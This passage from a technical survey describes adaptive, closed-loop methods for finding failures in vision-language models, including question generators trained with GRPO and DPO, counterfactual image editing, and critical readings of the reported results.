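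Forty people used both AdaVision and a version of its interface with the adaptive features switched off, for 15 to 20 minutes each. They found nearly twice as many failures with the full version. Twelve people found at least two distinct weaknesses using the full version, compared with one using the limited version. The limited version lacked topic suggestions, automatic labelling and searches based on past failures. In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues varied only the searches. Across 12 topics, with 100 pictures per topic, searches based on past failures found clearly more new failures once there were a few to start from. One of the researchers labelled all the pictures.

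The weaknesses also appeared in new pictures. When Gao and colleagues collected fresh images for 30 topics found with AdaVision, a strong image classifier failed on 28% of them, compared with 1.3% of ordinary pictures of the same objects. Human judgement helped because users could look at more examples and correct their idea of what was going wrong. They found, for instance, that the classifier wrongly detected microwaves in pictures of kitchen countertops.

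### Harder questions without the target's answers

Some systems make questions harder without using the target's replies. They are open-loop by the definition used so far, but a closed loop can use their rewriting methods.

*AutoBench-V* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) starts from a skill the user names, such as spatial understanding. A vision-language model, the examiner, breaks the skill into 24 narrower aspects and writes scene descriptions at three levels of difficulty. An image generator draws each scene, and simple questions such as "Is there a wooden chair in the image?" check whether the image matches the description. The examiner then writes the test question from the description.

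The method called "error-driven option adjustment" improves multiple-choice questions, but its name is misleading because the errors come from an examiner, not the target. The system shows the examiner a question with the correct option falsely marked as wrong. The examiner proposes another answer, and this plausible mistake replaces one of the weaker wrong options. The new option would therefore be the same for any target. The method does address a real fault, since before the adjustment, models that saw no image still answered roughly 40–60% of the questions correctly, and GPT-4o did better on hard questions than on easy ones. Afterwards, all the models' scores without the image fell sharply.

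With the images, average accuracy on spatial understanding fell from 54% on easy items to 21% on hard ones. Part of this drop probably comes from faulty items. People found that the question and reference answer matched in 95.2% of easy items but only 84.6% of hard ones. The system also allowed more mistakes in harder images, since easy drawings had to pass every check and the others only 80% of them. Bao and colleagues take scores below 25%, the chance level with four options, as a sign that the test is challenging, but wrong reference answers would also push scores that low.

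*KBE-DME* (Zhang, Zhang and Wan, 2025) extends questions from existing datasets without changing the image. GPT-4o breaks a question into short statements with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "birds, have colour, red and black". Some statements describe the picture and others give background knowledge. The system can then build a question from different facts in the same picture, or add an outside fact about the current answer and ask for that fact instead. It repeats the second method up to three times.

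One example starts with a picture of woodpeckers and the question "What kind of birds are those?" Each extension adds one reasoning step. The first asks for the birds' taxonomic order, the second for their typical habitat (forests), and the third for the main vegetation there (trees).

| Target | Original OK-VQA questions | One added fact | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.3% | 47.6% | 42.1% | 39.2% |
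| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.9% | 41.6% | 36.9% | 32.9% |
| LLaVA-OV-7B | 53.5% | 36.5% | 31.5% | 29.5% |

People judged 95% of a sample of 150 extended questions reasonable, so faulty items explain less of the decline than in AutoBench-V. But most of the added difficulty isn't visual. A target can recognise the woodpecker and still fail the first extension because it doesn't know the order Piciformes. It can also guess "trees" for the third extension when it sees only some kind of bird. Zhang, Zhang and Wan suggest that a large drop at the first step may mean that a model saw the original questions in training. LLaVA-OV's drop of 17 points is consistent with that, but it could also occur because a small model has less general knowledge. Choosing different facts from the same picture is the more useful half of the method for testing perception.

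### How much feedback and the choice of writer matter

CART compares adaptive testing with replaying fixed tests on a larger scale, though only for text. Zhang and colleagues kept Kimi K2.6 as the target and used seven models as test writers and judges, in all 49 combinations. When they replayed the stored tests unchanged, the judges recorded failures in 0–5.5% of cases. With adaptive writing, the rate ranged from 8.1% to 77.0% across the combinations.

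The gap shows that fixed tests can miss most of the failures a search finds, but it doesn't show how much feedback contributed. The adaptive runs also used a strong model to rewrite the tests, and that model might have found many of these failures without seeing any results. The comparison lacks a control in which the same model rewrites tests with the same budget but no record of earlier results. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of each component, and that the rates don't show how often the target fails in ordinary use.

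The choice of writer mattered much more than the choice of judge. GPT-5.5 was the most productive writer, with an average failure rate of 57.8%, compared with 25.8% for the next best, Grok 4.3. The choice of writer accounted for 73.9% of the variation between writer-judge combinations, the choice of judge for 5.6%, and the particular pairing for the remaining 20.5%. That last figure includes chance variation because each combination ran only once.

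Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model that writes the best tests is not necessarily the best judge of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the least productive writer, at 12.7%, but as a judge it recorded failures at nearly the highest rate, 28.0%. A judge that records more failures isn't necessarily more accurate, and the experiment had no human labels to show which judge was best. The choice of judge can still change the measured rate greatly. With GPT-5.5 writing, the rate was 27.7% when Claude Opus 4.8 judged and 77.0% when Gemini did. A builder should therefore choose the writer by the valid failures it finds and the judge by its agreement with people.

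### Prompting compared with training

Prompting needs almost no setup. Each round takes one call to the generator, one to the target and one to the verifier, and a tester can begin the same day and change the instructions after reading the first results. Training requires access to the generator's weights, hardware and thousands of judged questions before it becomes useful. Over a long run, training can become more efficient, because a prompted generator has to process the past cases again in every prompt.

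Testing separate images in parallel saves time, but the rounds on each image must run in sequence because each uses the result of the last. With parallel testing, less of what is learned on one image is used on the others, unless the system merges their records from time to time.

Prompting also has the advantage of leaving a readable record. In the street example, a tester can read the generator's hypothesis about a reflection and see which question tested it. The stated reason may not be what led the generator to write the question, but the tester can check it against the target's replies.

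In the comparison by Jain and colleagues, ConMe's prompting method found failures in 39.9% of valid questions and their trained generator in 47.6%. But both used a generator with 3 billion parameters. A model that small probably makes poor use of a list of past answers, and the main attraction of prompting is that the tester can use a much stronger model. None of these studies compared a trained small generator with a prompted leading model on the same images and budget.

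Jain and colleagues' figures suggest two weaknesses of prompting. Asking for harder questions made more of them invalid. Only 76.6% of the questions from ConMe's method were valid, against 83.7% when the same model wrote questions with no feedback. The questions were also repetitive in form. On a measure of how much their first two words varied (such as "How many" or "What colour"), ConMe's method scored 0.30, the same as with no feedback, while Jain and colleagues' trained generator scored 0.53. The topics of ConMe's questions did vary somewhat more than without feedback.

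A prompt full of past failures encourages near-duplicate tests, because the generator tends to imitate its examples. To counter this, AutoBench-V tracks which words appear together in its scene descriptions and excludes the best-connected ones from later rounds, adding a few more each time. CART requires the generator to make each new test differ from recent ones in features such as setting or format, and to record which features changed. Neither method fully prevents repetition. Once a test drops out of the short list in CART's prompt, the generator can write nearly the same one again, so a long run also needs to check each new question against the full record.

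## Training a model to write questions the target gets wrong

The alternative to prompting is to update the generator's weights with what the loop learns. Nobody has a set of ideal test questions for the generator to imitate, because the best questions depend on weaknesses in the target that the tester doesn't know yet. Reinforcement learning doesn't need such a set. The generator writes questions, the system scores each one, and the trainer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring questions more likely.

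### Learning from scores

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step its weights determine the probability of every possible token, and the program draws one at random according to those probabilities. The model can therefore write different questions from the same photograph and instructions on different attempts, and the target may get some of them wrong.

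Supervised fine-tuning changes the generator's weights to make a question that someone else wrote more probable. Reinforcement learning uses the generator's own questions, and the score determines the direction and size of the change. A question that scores better than expected becomes more probable, along with similar questions, while one that scores worse becomes less probable.

The trainer can't directly calculate which wording is most likely to make the target answer wrongly, because a question consists of separate words and can't change by tiny amounts. It has to try questions and check the target's replies. Since training needs only those replies, testers can use a commercial model with secret weights as the target, provided they can pay for the queries.

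### The reward, term by term

Jain and colleagues use Qwen2.5-VL with 3 or 7 billion parameters as the generator. Their targets are the same two models and Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters. The generator writes two questions for each of 1,000 COCO photographs.

The generator earns a reward only if its question is valid and the target answers it wrongly. It receives a penalty for an invalid question. The semantic diversity term raises the reward when the question differs in meaning from those in the image's memory bank of earlier failures. The lexical diversity term raises it when the question's first two words have been rare so far. For example, after many questions starting with "How many", another one earns less than the first question starting with "What shape".

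A simplified formula shows how these terms work together:

r = v × f × (1 + s + l) − p × (1 − v)

Here v is 1 if the question is valid and 0 otherwise, and f is 1 if the target's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. The value s is how novel the question's meaning is, and l is how novel its opening words are, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The penalty p is 1. The formula's equal weights and the values below are invented. The photograph is the earlier street scene, with three bicycles at a railing and one of them reflected in a shop window. The memory bank already holds a question about baskets that the target got wrong.

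| Question | v | f | s | l | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh: "Which of the three bicycles does the shop window reflect?" | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| Repetitive: "How many bicycles at the railing have a basket?" | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Easy: "How many bicycles are leaning against the railing?" | 1 | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| Invalid: "How many bicycles are for sale inside the shop?" | 0 | – | – | – | −1 |

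The repetitive question exposed a real failure but gets less than half the reward of the fresh one. Without the penalty, the invalid question would get a reward of 0, and training would discourage it no more than a valid question that the target answered correctly.

### From rewards to changes in the weights

A reward of 1.2 is hard to interpret on its own, because it is poor for a photograph where the target fails almost every question but good for an easy one. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older training method, trains a second model to predict the expected reward. This second model is usually about as large as the model it helps train, so it takes a lot of memory and computation.

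Jain and colleagues use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a model on mathematics problems. GRPO replaces the prediction with an average. The generator makes G attempts at the same photograph, and the trainer compares each attempt's reward with the mean of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Aᵢ is the advantage of attempt i, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread around their mean. If the four questions in the table form one group, with one question per attempt, their rewards have a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of about 1.35. The fresh question gets an advantage of 1.41, the repetitive one 0.37, the easy one −0.52 and the invalid one −1.26. Training makes the first two more likely and the last two less likely. Without the diversity terms, the fresh and repetitive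 questions would each get a reward of 1 and an advantage of 0.90, so training would encourage more questions about baskets as strongly as questions about something new.

The trainer then changes the weights to maximise this quantity, averaged over the tokens of each attempt and over the attempts in the group:

min(w × Aᵢ, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aᵢ) − β × D

The ratio w is a token's probability under the updated generator divided by its probability when the generator wrote it. Raising w × Aᵢ makes the tokens of good attempts more probable and those of bad attempts less probable. The clip function keeps w between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, raising the probability of a token in a successful question by more than 20% brings no further gain, which limits how much one lucky question can change the generator in a single update.

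D is the KL divergence, which measures how far the generator's probabilities have moved from those of a reference copy, often the model as it was before training. The constant β sets the size of the penalty for this movement. The penalty helps keep the questions readable, because the reference copy writes ordinary sentences.

*DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 attempts and a β of 0.04. With groups of that size, one pass over 1,000 photographs would take 64,000 attempts, and every question in them would need a reply from the target and a verdict from the verifier.

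### Weak points of GRPO in test writing

*RePO* (2025) points out that if all attempts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing from that photograph. This is likely early in training if a strong target answers every question correctly. DAPO, one of the GRPO variants compared in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), leaves out such groups, which saves computation. But if no group contains a question the target gets wrong, the builder needs a better starting generator.

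Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to rare failures. Suppose a failure earns 1, a pass earns 0, and the generator makes eight attempts. If the target fails four times, each failure has an advantage of 1. If it fails once, that failure has an advantage of about 2.65. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this a difficulty bias and proposes Dr. GRPO, which skips the division. The two advantages are then 0.5 and 0.875, so the lone failure still counts for more, but by a smaller factor. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that the extra weight may fall on the hardest cases, where a rare success is especially informative.

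In test writing, however, a lone failure is also more likely to be a grading error. Suppose the verifier wrongly rejects 5% of correct replies. When the target answers all eight questions about a photograph correctly, the verifier will reject exactly one of the replies about 28% of the time. Dividing by the standard deviation will then push the generator strongly towards that question.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* also describes a length bias in GRPO. GRPO averages over the tokens of each output, so a long bad output receives a smaller penalty per token than a short bad one. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends Dr. GRPO when outputs get longer and accuracy does not improve. Jain and colleagues found that their questions also grew longer during training, and they take this as a sign of growing complexity. If they used standard GRPO, part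 of the growth could come from this bias.

### What the trained generators found

In the main comparison, Qwen2.5-VL-3B was both the generator and the target. Besides ConMe and the untrained generator, Jain and colleagues tested expert iteration, which repeatedly fine-tunes a generator on its own successful questions, and supervised fine-tuning on questions from existing benchmarks. The third column is validity multiplied by the failure rate, which gives the number of usable failures each method gets per 100 questions.

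| Method | Valid | Failure rate | Valid failures per 100 questions | Semantic diversity | Lexical diversity | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 83.73% | 32.20% | 27 | 56.27 | 0.30 | 109 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 83.86% | 37.02% | 31 | 43.80 | 0.23 | 99 |
| Expert iteration | 88.37% | 38.36% | 34 | 53.42 | 0.19 | 103 |
| ConMe | 76.63% | 39.89% | 31 | 61.78 | 0.30 | 107 |
| Reinforcement learning (RL) | 83.44% | 47.58% | 40 | 64.96 | 0.53 | 126 |
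| Fine-tuning, then RL | 86.70% | 50.73% | 44 | 85.41 | 0.57 | 109 |

ConMe had the highest failure rate of the methods without reinforcement learning, but it also wrote the most invalid questions, so expert iteration produced more valid failures. Reinforcement learning produced six more valid failures per 100 questions than expert iteration, a smaller gain than it made over the untrained generator. A separate grader produced the final scores, so the gain is less likely to consist of grading errors.

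Fine-tuning on benchmark questions before reinforcement learning raised validity, the failure rate and both diversity scores, but the number of skills fell back to 109, the same as without any training. This version suits a tester who wants many failures, but the lower skill count is a reason to skip the fine-tuning when looking for unfamiliar kinds of failure.

Jain and colleagues conclude that their method uncovered 16% more failures than the best baseline, but that figure compares the number of skills, 126 against 109. They also list 11 skills that only the trained generators explored, including damage detection and hierarchical reasoning, with an average failure rate of about 50%. A version of the abstract published by Mila, a research institute in Montreal, counts 36 new failure modes instead. These counts need some caution because they depend on how a program groups the labels. For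 example, the paper lists user interface recognition among the skills that the trained generators missed, yet elsewhere reports a failure rate of 56.6% on it for the same generator and target.

The mix of questions the generator wrote changed during training. Questions about spatial relations appeared at a steady rate. Questions that required estimating quantities or recognising interactions were common early and then declined, while questions about identity and anomalies became frequent only late. Jain and colleagues interpret this as a move from obvious weaknesses to less obvious ones. A tester who stops once the failure rate looks high enough may therefore miss the kinds of question that appear late.

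### Collapse onto one type of question

The most informative experiment removed parts of the reward one at a time.

| Reward, in addition to valid failures | Valid | Failure rate | Semantic diversity | Lexical diversity | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both diversity terms, no penalty | 75.82% | 47.47% | 63.25 | 0.56 | 123 |
| Penalty only | 89.67% | 66.70% | 59.29 | 0.16 | 108 |
| Penalty and semantic diversity | 87.18% | 56.54% | 68.48 | 0.19 | 118 |
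| All terms | 83.44% | 47.58% | 64.96 | 0.53 | 126 |

When the reward included neither diversity term, the target failed two thirds of the valid questions, by far the highest rate in the comparison. But the generator had settled on a narrow set of templates, such as questions beginning with "How many". Lexical diversity fell from 0.53 to 0.16, and the number of skills fell from 126 to 108. The target itself had not changed, so a tester can't learn about it from the failure rate on an adaptive test without also knowing the reward and how varied the questions were.

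The collapsed generator is still useful for repairing the weakness it found, because it wrote more valid questions and the target shows that weakness repeatedly. It is a poor tool for surveying weaknesses, since thousands of counting failures may all reveal the same one.

Rewarding new meanings but not new openings raised the number of skills to 118 but left lexical diversity at 0.19. The generator could start every question with "How many" and ask about wheels, windows or spoons, since each question still differed in meaning from the last. Adding the lexical term made the openings more varied but slightly lowered semantic diversity, so the two terms partly conflict.

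The number of words counted as the opening also mattered. When the reward used only the first word, lexical diversity was 0.16 again, because the generator could satisfy the rule by swapping "What" for "How" and changing little else. Lexical diversity was 0.53 with two words, 0.45 with three and 0.32 with four. These results are partly circular, because the diversity measure is also based on the first two words, so the two-word reward trains the generator directly on that measure. The number of skills also peaked with two words, at 126, and is better evidence that the questions really varied because the reward didn't include it.

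Other measures of variety miss different kinds of repetition. Xu and colleagues use the distinct ratio, the share of an image's questions that remain after removing duplicates. Their trained generator scored 91.5%, or about two duplicates among the 24 questions for each image. But a generator could use one template on every image and still score 100%, because the measure doesn't compare questions across images.

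Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Visual Questioner*, measure how much questions differ in meaning. A program turns each question into a list of numbers, so that questions with similar meanings have similar lists. It then calculates the cosine similarity of every pair, which is 1 when the lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction. Diversity is 1 minus the average similarity. If three questions have pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, the average is 0.6 and the diversity is 0.4. This measure detects paraphrases, but like the distinct ratio, it covers one image at a time, so a tester should also count templates or skills over the whole collection.

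Collapse is common with GRPO. *ROAM-GRPO* (2026) describes how a model trained only on whether its final answers are correct tends to concentrate on the solutions it found first, because the reward does not encourage it to explore others. An independent project, *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (2026), shows how extreme this can become. Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to rewrite English texts so that translation programs would handle them badly. After 3,500 training steps, the pair "high high" appeared 1,965 times in the rewritten texts, while the most frequent pair in the original texts, "go to", had appeared 29 times.

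The collapse happened although the reward included terms for grammar, length and closeness to the original meaning. In earlier runs, the closeness term kept rising as the rewrite came closer to the original, which led the model to make only minimal edits and collapse sooner. Zogaj and colleagues replaced this term with a threshold, so that any rewrite close enough in meaning earned the same bonus. They also selected the model from step 2,000, before the collapse, judging it by readability and variety as well as difficulty.

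At that point, an automatic score of translation quality was 0.63 for the original texts and 0.48 for the trained model's rewrites. The same model, untrained but given the same instructions, produced rewrites that scored 0.64, so instructions alone had not made the texts harder. This supports training a small model over prompting it.

### More questions per image and larger models

Asking more questions about each image lowers the chance that each one makes the target fail, but it reveals more failures and covers more skills in total. The first question tends to use up the easiest weakness. With one question per image, Jain and colleagues' target failed 49.4% of the valid questions and the test covered 78 skills. With two, the figures were 47.6% and 126, and with four, they were 42.8% and 137. The target failed about 0.4, 0.8 and 1.4 valid questions per image, respectively. However, four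 questions per image require twice as many queries as two, and some of the additional skills would probably have appeared with any larger set of questions.

The next comparison varied both models. Failure rates for expert iteration are in the last column.

| Generator | Target | Failure rate (RL) | Skills (RL) | Failure rate (expert iteration) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 47.58% | 126 | 38.36% |
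| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 44.55% | 103 | 28.73% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen3-VL-8B | 29.37% | 116 | 23.67% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 51.33% | 121 | 40.69% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.25% | 96 | 31.46% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B | 38.97% | 104 | 26.76% |

The larger generator found more failures in every target. With reinforcement learning, the gain was about 4 percentage points against the 3B target and nearly 10 against each of the others. A low failure rate can therefore mean that the generator is too weak for the target. But the larger generator also covered fewer skills each time, which the paper's discussion doesn't mention. It seems to have exploited weaknesses more effectively without searching more widely.

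Jain and colleagues' claim that failure rates fall consistently as targets grow holds for the 3B generator, but with the 7B generator the 7B target failed more often than the 3B one. The low rates for Qwen3-VL-8B may owe little to its size, as it has only slightly more parameters than the 7B model and belongs to a newer series. The advantage of reinforcement learning over expert iteration is largest for the 7B target, at 16 and 23 points, and smaller for the 8B one, although the paper describes it as growing against stronger targets.

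### FuzzingRL: learning from pairs

Before training starts, Xu and colleagues structure the search by combining their 24 skills with eight ways of varying a question, which they call fuzzing roles. The skill sets the subject of the question, such as counting or distance, and the role sets how the question changes. The paper's questions include the altered reference point and the 20 hypothetical cars mentioned earlier, as well as negated forms and choices turned into yes/no questions. The yes/no questions exploit models' tendency to answer "yes" too often.

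The roles provide variety that Jain and colleagues have to get through the reward. They also help a model that hasn't been trained to write these questions. When Xu and colleagues put examples of the roles in Qwen2.5-VL-72B's prompt, the target's failure rate on the model's questions rose from 6.7% to 14.7%, and the share of unanswerable questions fell from 9.3% to 2.3%. With GPT-4o as the question writer, the failure rate rose by only 2 points.

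Xu and colleagues then fine-tune Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the generator, training it in rounds against a fixed target, Qwen2.5-VL-32B. They use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues presented in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). DPO trains a model on pairs of outputs in which one is better than the other. When the outputs are questions, the target's replies can be used to rank them, with a valid question that the target gets wrong placed above one that it gets right.

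DPO pursues the same goal as reinforcement learning with a KL term, namely a high reward without straying far from a reference model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result about the best possible solution. For a reward r, the ideal generator π* gives a question y the probability

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where π_ref is the reference model and Z is the number that makes all the probabilities add up to 1. The ideal generator thus starts from the reference model's probabilities and raises those of questions with a high reward. Calculating Z would mean summing over every possible question, which is impractical. Rearranging the formula gives the reward in terms of the probabilities:

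r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

Rafailov and colleagues next assume that the chance of one output beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards, a standard assumption known as the Bradley–Terry model. Both questions in a pair concern the same image, so they share the same Z, and it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is a quantity that the trainer can minimise directly:

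L = −log σ(β log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)))

Here π is the generator in training, y_w the better question, y_l the worse one, and σ a function that turns any number into a probability. At the start the generator equals the reference model, so both ratios are 1 and L is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the better question and halves that of the worse, the expression inside σ rises from 0 to 0.14 and L falls to 0.63. The updates are strongest for pairs that the generator still ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that leaving out this weighting could make a model's text degenerate.

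Unlike GRPO, DPO can train on a stored batch of questions and replies, without querying the target during the update. The batch becomes outdated as the generator changes, which is a reason to train in rounds and collect new replies for each. DPO also uses only the order within each pair, not the size of the gap. In the street example, the fresh and the repetitive question both rank above the easy one, and DPO would treat those two preferences alike. A builder who wants to favour the fresh question over the repetitive one has to pair them with each other.

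### What FuzzingRL's figures show

Over four rounds, Qwen2.5-VL-32B's accuracy on the generated questions fell from 86.58% to 65.53%. More training would have lowered it further, but Xu and colleagues stopped there because the questions were becoming less effective against other models.

The paper also reports a larger increase, with training raising the failure rate on questions written by Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 0% to 34.47%. The 0% is misleading because people judged all the untrained model's questions unanswerable. That left no valid questions for a target to fail, so the failure rate is undefined. The increase therefore combines learning to write answerable questions with learning to write hard ones. The rise from the fine-tuned generator's 13.4% is a better estimate of what the four rounds achieved.

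The model was also probably capable of writing an answerable question. In Jain and colleagues' tests, the smaller 3B model from the same series wrote valid questions 84% of the time without training. Liang and colleagues, who used both sizes, describe their untrained models' questions as valid but simple. An unsuitable prompt or a formatting problem seems more likely to explain a rate of exactly 100%.

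A second problem is that the paper may attribute these figures to the wrong target. It reports the 34.47% failure rate, like the rates for the other question writers, as GPT-4o's. But 34.47% is exactly the failure rate that follows from Qwen2.5-VL-32B's accuracy of 65.53%. In a later comparison, GPT-4o answers 83.86% of the trained generator's questions correctly, a failure rate of only about 16%. The simplest explanation is that the figures are for Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

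If so, the comparison with other question writers should also be read differently. GPT-4o's questions had a failure rate of 7.6% and Qwen2.5-VL-72B's had 6.7%, but neither model had received feedback from the target, while the trained generator had spent four rounds learning that target's weaknesses. Its lead would then show that training against a target works, but not that a small trained model writes harder questions in general.

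Xu and colleagues report a "clear synergy" between the roles and the training, but their figures don't show that the two together achieve more than the sum of their separate gains. Removing the examples of the roles from the trained generator's prompt lowered its failure rate by 3 points, from 34.47% to 31.26%, whereas the untrained 72B model had gained 8 points from the same examples. The roles may have had most of their effect during training, in which case the generator no longer needed them in its prompt.

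### Rewarding something other than failure

Liang and colleagues train a model to write questions that require careful looking and reasoning, without rewarding it for a target's mistakes. In each round, the current model proposes questions about unlabelled images, and the original, untrained model rewrites them to be harder. The original model then discards those that are ambiguous, unanswerable or no harder than before. The current model learns from 10,000 of the remaining questions through supervised fine-tuning. Rewriting with the original model adds variation that the trained model may have lost.

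GPT-5.4 scores the questions on how hard the evidence is to find, how much of the image it covers, and how much interpretation and spatial reasoning the answer requires. The average of these scores and the diversity measure rose for Qwen2.5-VL-3B from 0.25 to 0.45 after one round and 0.50 after two, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4's scores correlated only modestly with people's, from 0.36 for coverage of the image to 0.66 for interpretation.

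Fine-tuning on the model's raw questions raised the average to 0.35 but lowered diversity from 0.28 to 0.26. Rewriting the questions raised diversity to 0.32, and filtering them raised it to 0.35. Training on questions from an existing dataset lowered diversity to 0.17, much as supervised fine-tuning narrowed the questions in Jain and colleagues' experiment. Generating the data for one round took about 24 hours on a graphics processor and training took another one to three, so a small team could use the method.

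Because this loop is open, it doesn't show which questions a target would fail. The quality score can't replace the failure rate, since every current model may answer a demanding question correctly and a simple question may expose a serious weakness. Liang and colleagues' generator would still be a reasonable starting point for reinforcement learning because it already writes grounded and fairly varied questions.

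Other systems generate questions to teach a model, which requires a different reward. *π-Play* (2026), which trains an examiner and a student on search tasks, penalises questions that the student always gets right or always gets wrong, because the student learns nothing from the easy ones and the others may have no findable answer. *VisPlay* (2026), which works with images, trains both the questioner and the answerer with GRPO, so the model under test keeps changing. *Ask-E* (2026) assesses whether a model can write questions that match another model's ability.

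A tester shouldn't copy *π-Play*'s penalty for questions that the target always fails. The penalty suits *π-Play* because a student learns more from tasks that it sometimes solves. In a test, a valid question that the target always fails is the clearest sign of a weakness that the loop can produce, so the verifier has to separate hard questions from impossible ones.

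## Changing the image as well as the question

A model asked how many legs a peacock has can answer "two" without using the picture, because birds have two legs. Changing the picture can reveal this, but rewording the question won't. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a picture of a three-legged peacock for which models often still answer "two".

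A counterfactual image is one edited or generated to differ from an original in a chosen respect. In a closed loop, the generator writes an instruction and a separate image model carries it out. The tester then has to determine what the new image actually shows and whether the reference answer is still correct.

### Three ways to alter an image

The examples use the earlier kitchen photograph with the red and blue mugs.

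| Method | Example | Reference answer | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple transform | Flip the picture left to right, crop it or add noise | Stays the same or changes by a fixed rule | Lettering becomes mirror writing, or the mug disappears |
| Instructed edit | "Make the mug beside the kettle green" | Stays the same if the edit doesn't concern the question, otherwise changes as instructed | The editor does too little, or changes the blue mug as well |
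| New image from a modified caption | A caption of the kitchen that adds a third mug on a shelf | Needs a fresh check | The image model omits, adds or moves objects |

A short program can apply a simple transform exactly, using almost no compute. After a horizontal flip, the mug beside the kettle is still red, but "left" and "right" are swapped in any answer that contains them. Some changes are less obvious, such as the different time shown by a mirrored clock face. Cropping can make a question unanswerable, and enough noise will prevent even people from answering, so a tester should confirm that people can still answer at the chosen level. Transforms also add no new content, so a flipped image of the kitchen still contains the same two mugs.

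Instructed edits can add content, and they allow two kinds of test. The first leaves everything the question depends on unchanged, so the answer should stay the same, and a target that changes its answer was distracted. The second alters the fact in question, so the answer should change with it. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) gives a practical way to know the new answer in advance. Given a multiple-choice question, a model picks a wrong option that one local edit could make true and writes the instruction for that edit. It must reject any option that would leave two plausible answers.

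The target's wrong answers can also determine how to edit the image. *DreamRealm* (2026), which produces training data, takes a wrong answer and edits the picture until that answer is right. In one example, a giraffe is looking left but the wrong answer is "looking right", so the editor turns the giraffe's head. A tester could use the original and edited pictures as two test items. A target that answers "looking right" both times is probably not using the direction of the head.

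A new image generated from a caption can keep only what the caption describes, and the image model fills in the rest. The old reference answer may no longer apply, even if the caption includes the relevant fact, because the image model may not have followed the caption.

### Vision-Language Bootstrapping: a new picture with the old answer

In *Dynamic Multimodal Evaluation with Flexible Complexity by Vision-Language Bootstrapping*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) presented an early system of this kind, designed to refresh public benchmarks whose images had leaked into training data. In the worst case they found, about 84% of a benchmark's images had a close match in a public training set. Their method changes the image, the question or both, but keeps the original answer.

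It alters images in three ways:

- To add an object, GPT-4V suggests objects that wouldn't affect the answer, with a position for each, and an image editor paints one in.
- To remove an object, a segmentation model outlines and numbers everything in the picture, GPT-4V chooses what can go, and the editor erases it.
- To expand the picture, the editor invents more background around it, by default to 1.5 times the original size.

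The system can change the question by substituting synonyms, rephrasing the sentence, or adding a passage of relevant or irrelevant text. It then gives the change to a judge, the open model InternVL-2, which checks whether the old answer is still correct. If the judge rejects the change, the system tries again, and after five failures it uses the original.

Adding objects to the images lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on SEEDBench, a multiple-choice benchmark, from 77.6% to 70.9%. Expanding the images lowered it to 73.7%, and removing objects raised it slightly, to 78.1%. Scores fell much further on MMvet, a benchmark with free-form answers, when an added object was combined with irrelevant text. GPT-4o dropped from 73.9% to 43.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 70.8% to 26.1%. Part of that drop reflects how the models handle distracting text and is weak evidence about their vision.

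Twenty people checked 2,100 altered items and, by majority vote, found that the correct answer was unchanged in 96% of the image changes and 97% of the question changes. The 4% error rate for images is large relative to the measured effects. If 4% of the new pictures had a different correct answer, GPT-4o could lose about 3 points on SEEDBench without making any additional mistakes, which is nearly half of the 6.7-point drop from adding objects. The fallback to the original picture has the opposite effect, hiding some of the difficulty. InternVL-2 was also one of the models under test, which a tester should avoid, although its scores fell about as much as the others'.

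The system is open-loop. It can show that clutter hurts a model, but it doesn't search for the particular clutter that hurts it most.

### AuditDM: learning which images to ask for

AuditDM, the system by Liu and colleagues that treats agreement among reference models as the correct answer, does carry out such a search. Its generator is Gemma3-4B, a small vision-language model, which receives a photograph and one of three prompts:

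- Write a question that the visible content of the image can answer.
- Write one specific editing command that keeps the scene plausible. FLUX.1-Kontext-dev, an image editor, carries it out.
- Write a detailed caption of the image with small alterations. FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, draws a new picture from it.

The system can replace the question, the image, or both. The reward is 1 if the target's answer differs in meaning from the reference answer and 0 otherwise. GRPO training updates only the generator's weights, so the generator learns which words lead the fixed image models to draw pictures that the target misreads.

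AuditDM takes the reference answer from models that look at the finished picture, which helps it avoid recording the editor's mistakes as the target's failures. Suppose the generator requests a dog with five legs, the editor draws four, and the target correctly answers four. AuditDM's reference models would also answer four. A system that took the reference answer from the command would record a failure, and its generator would learn to request things that the editor can't draw.

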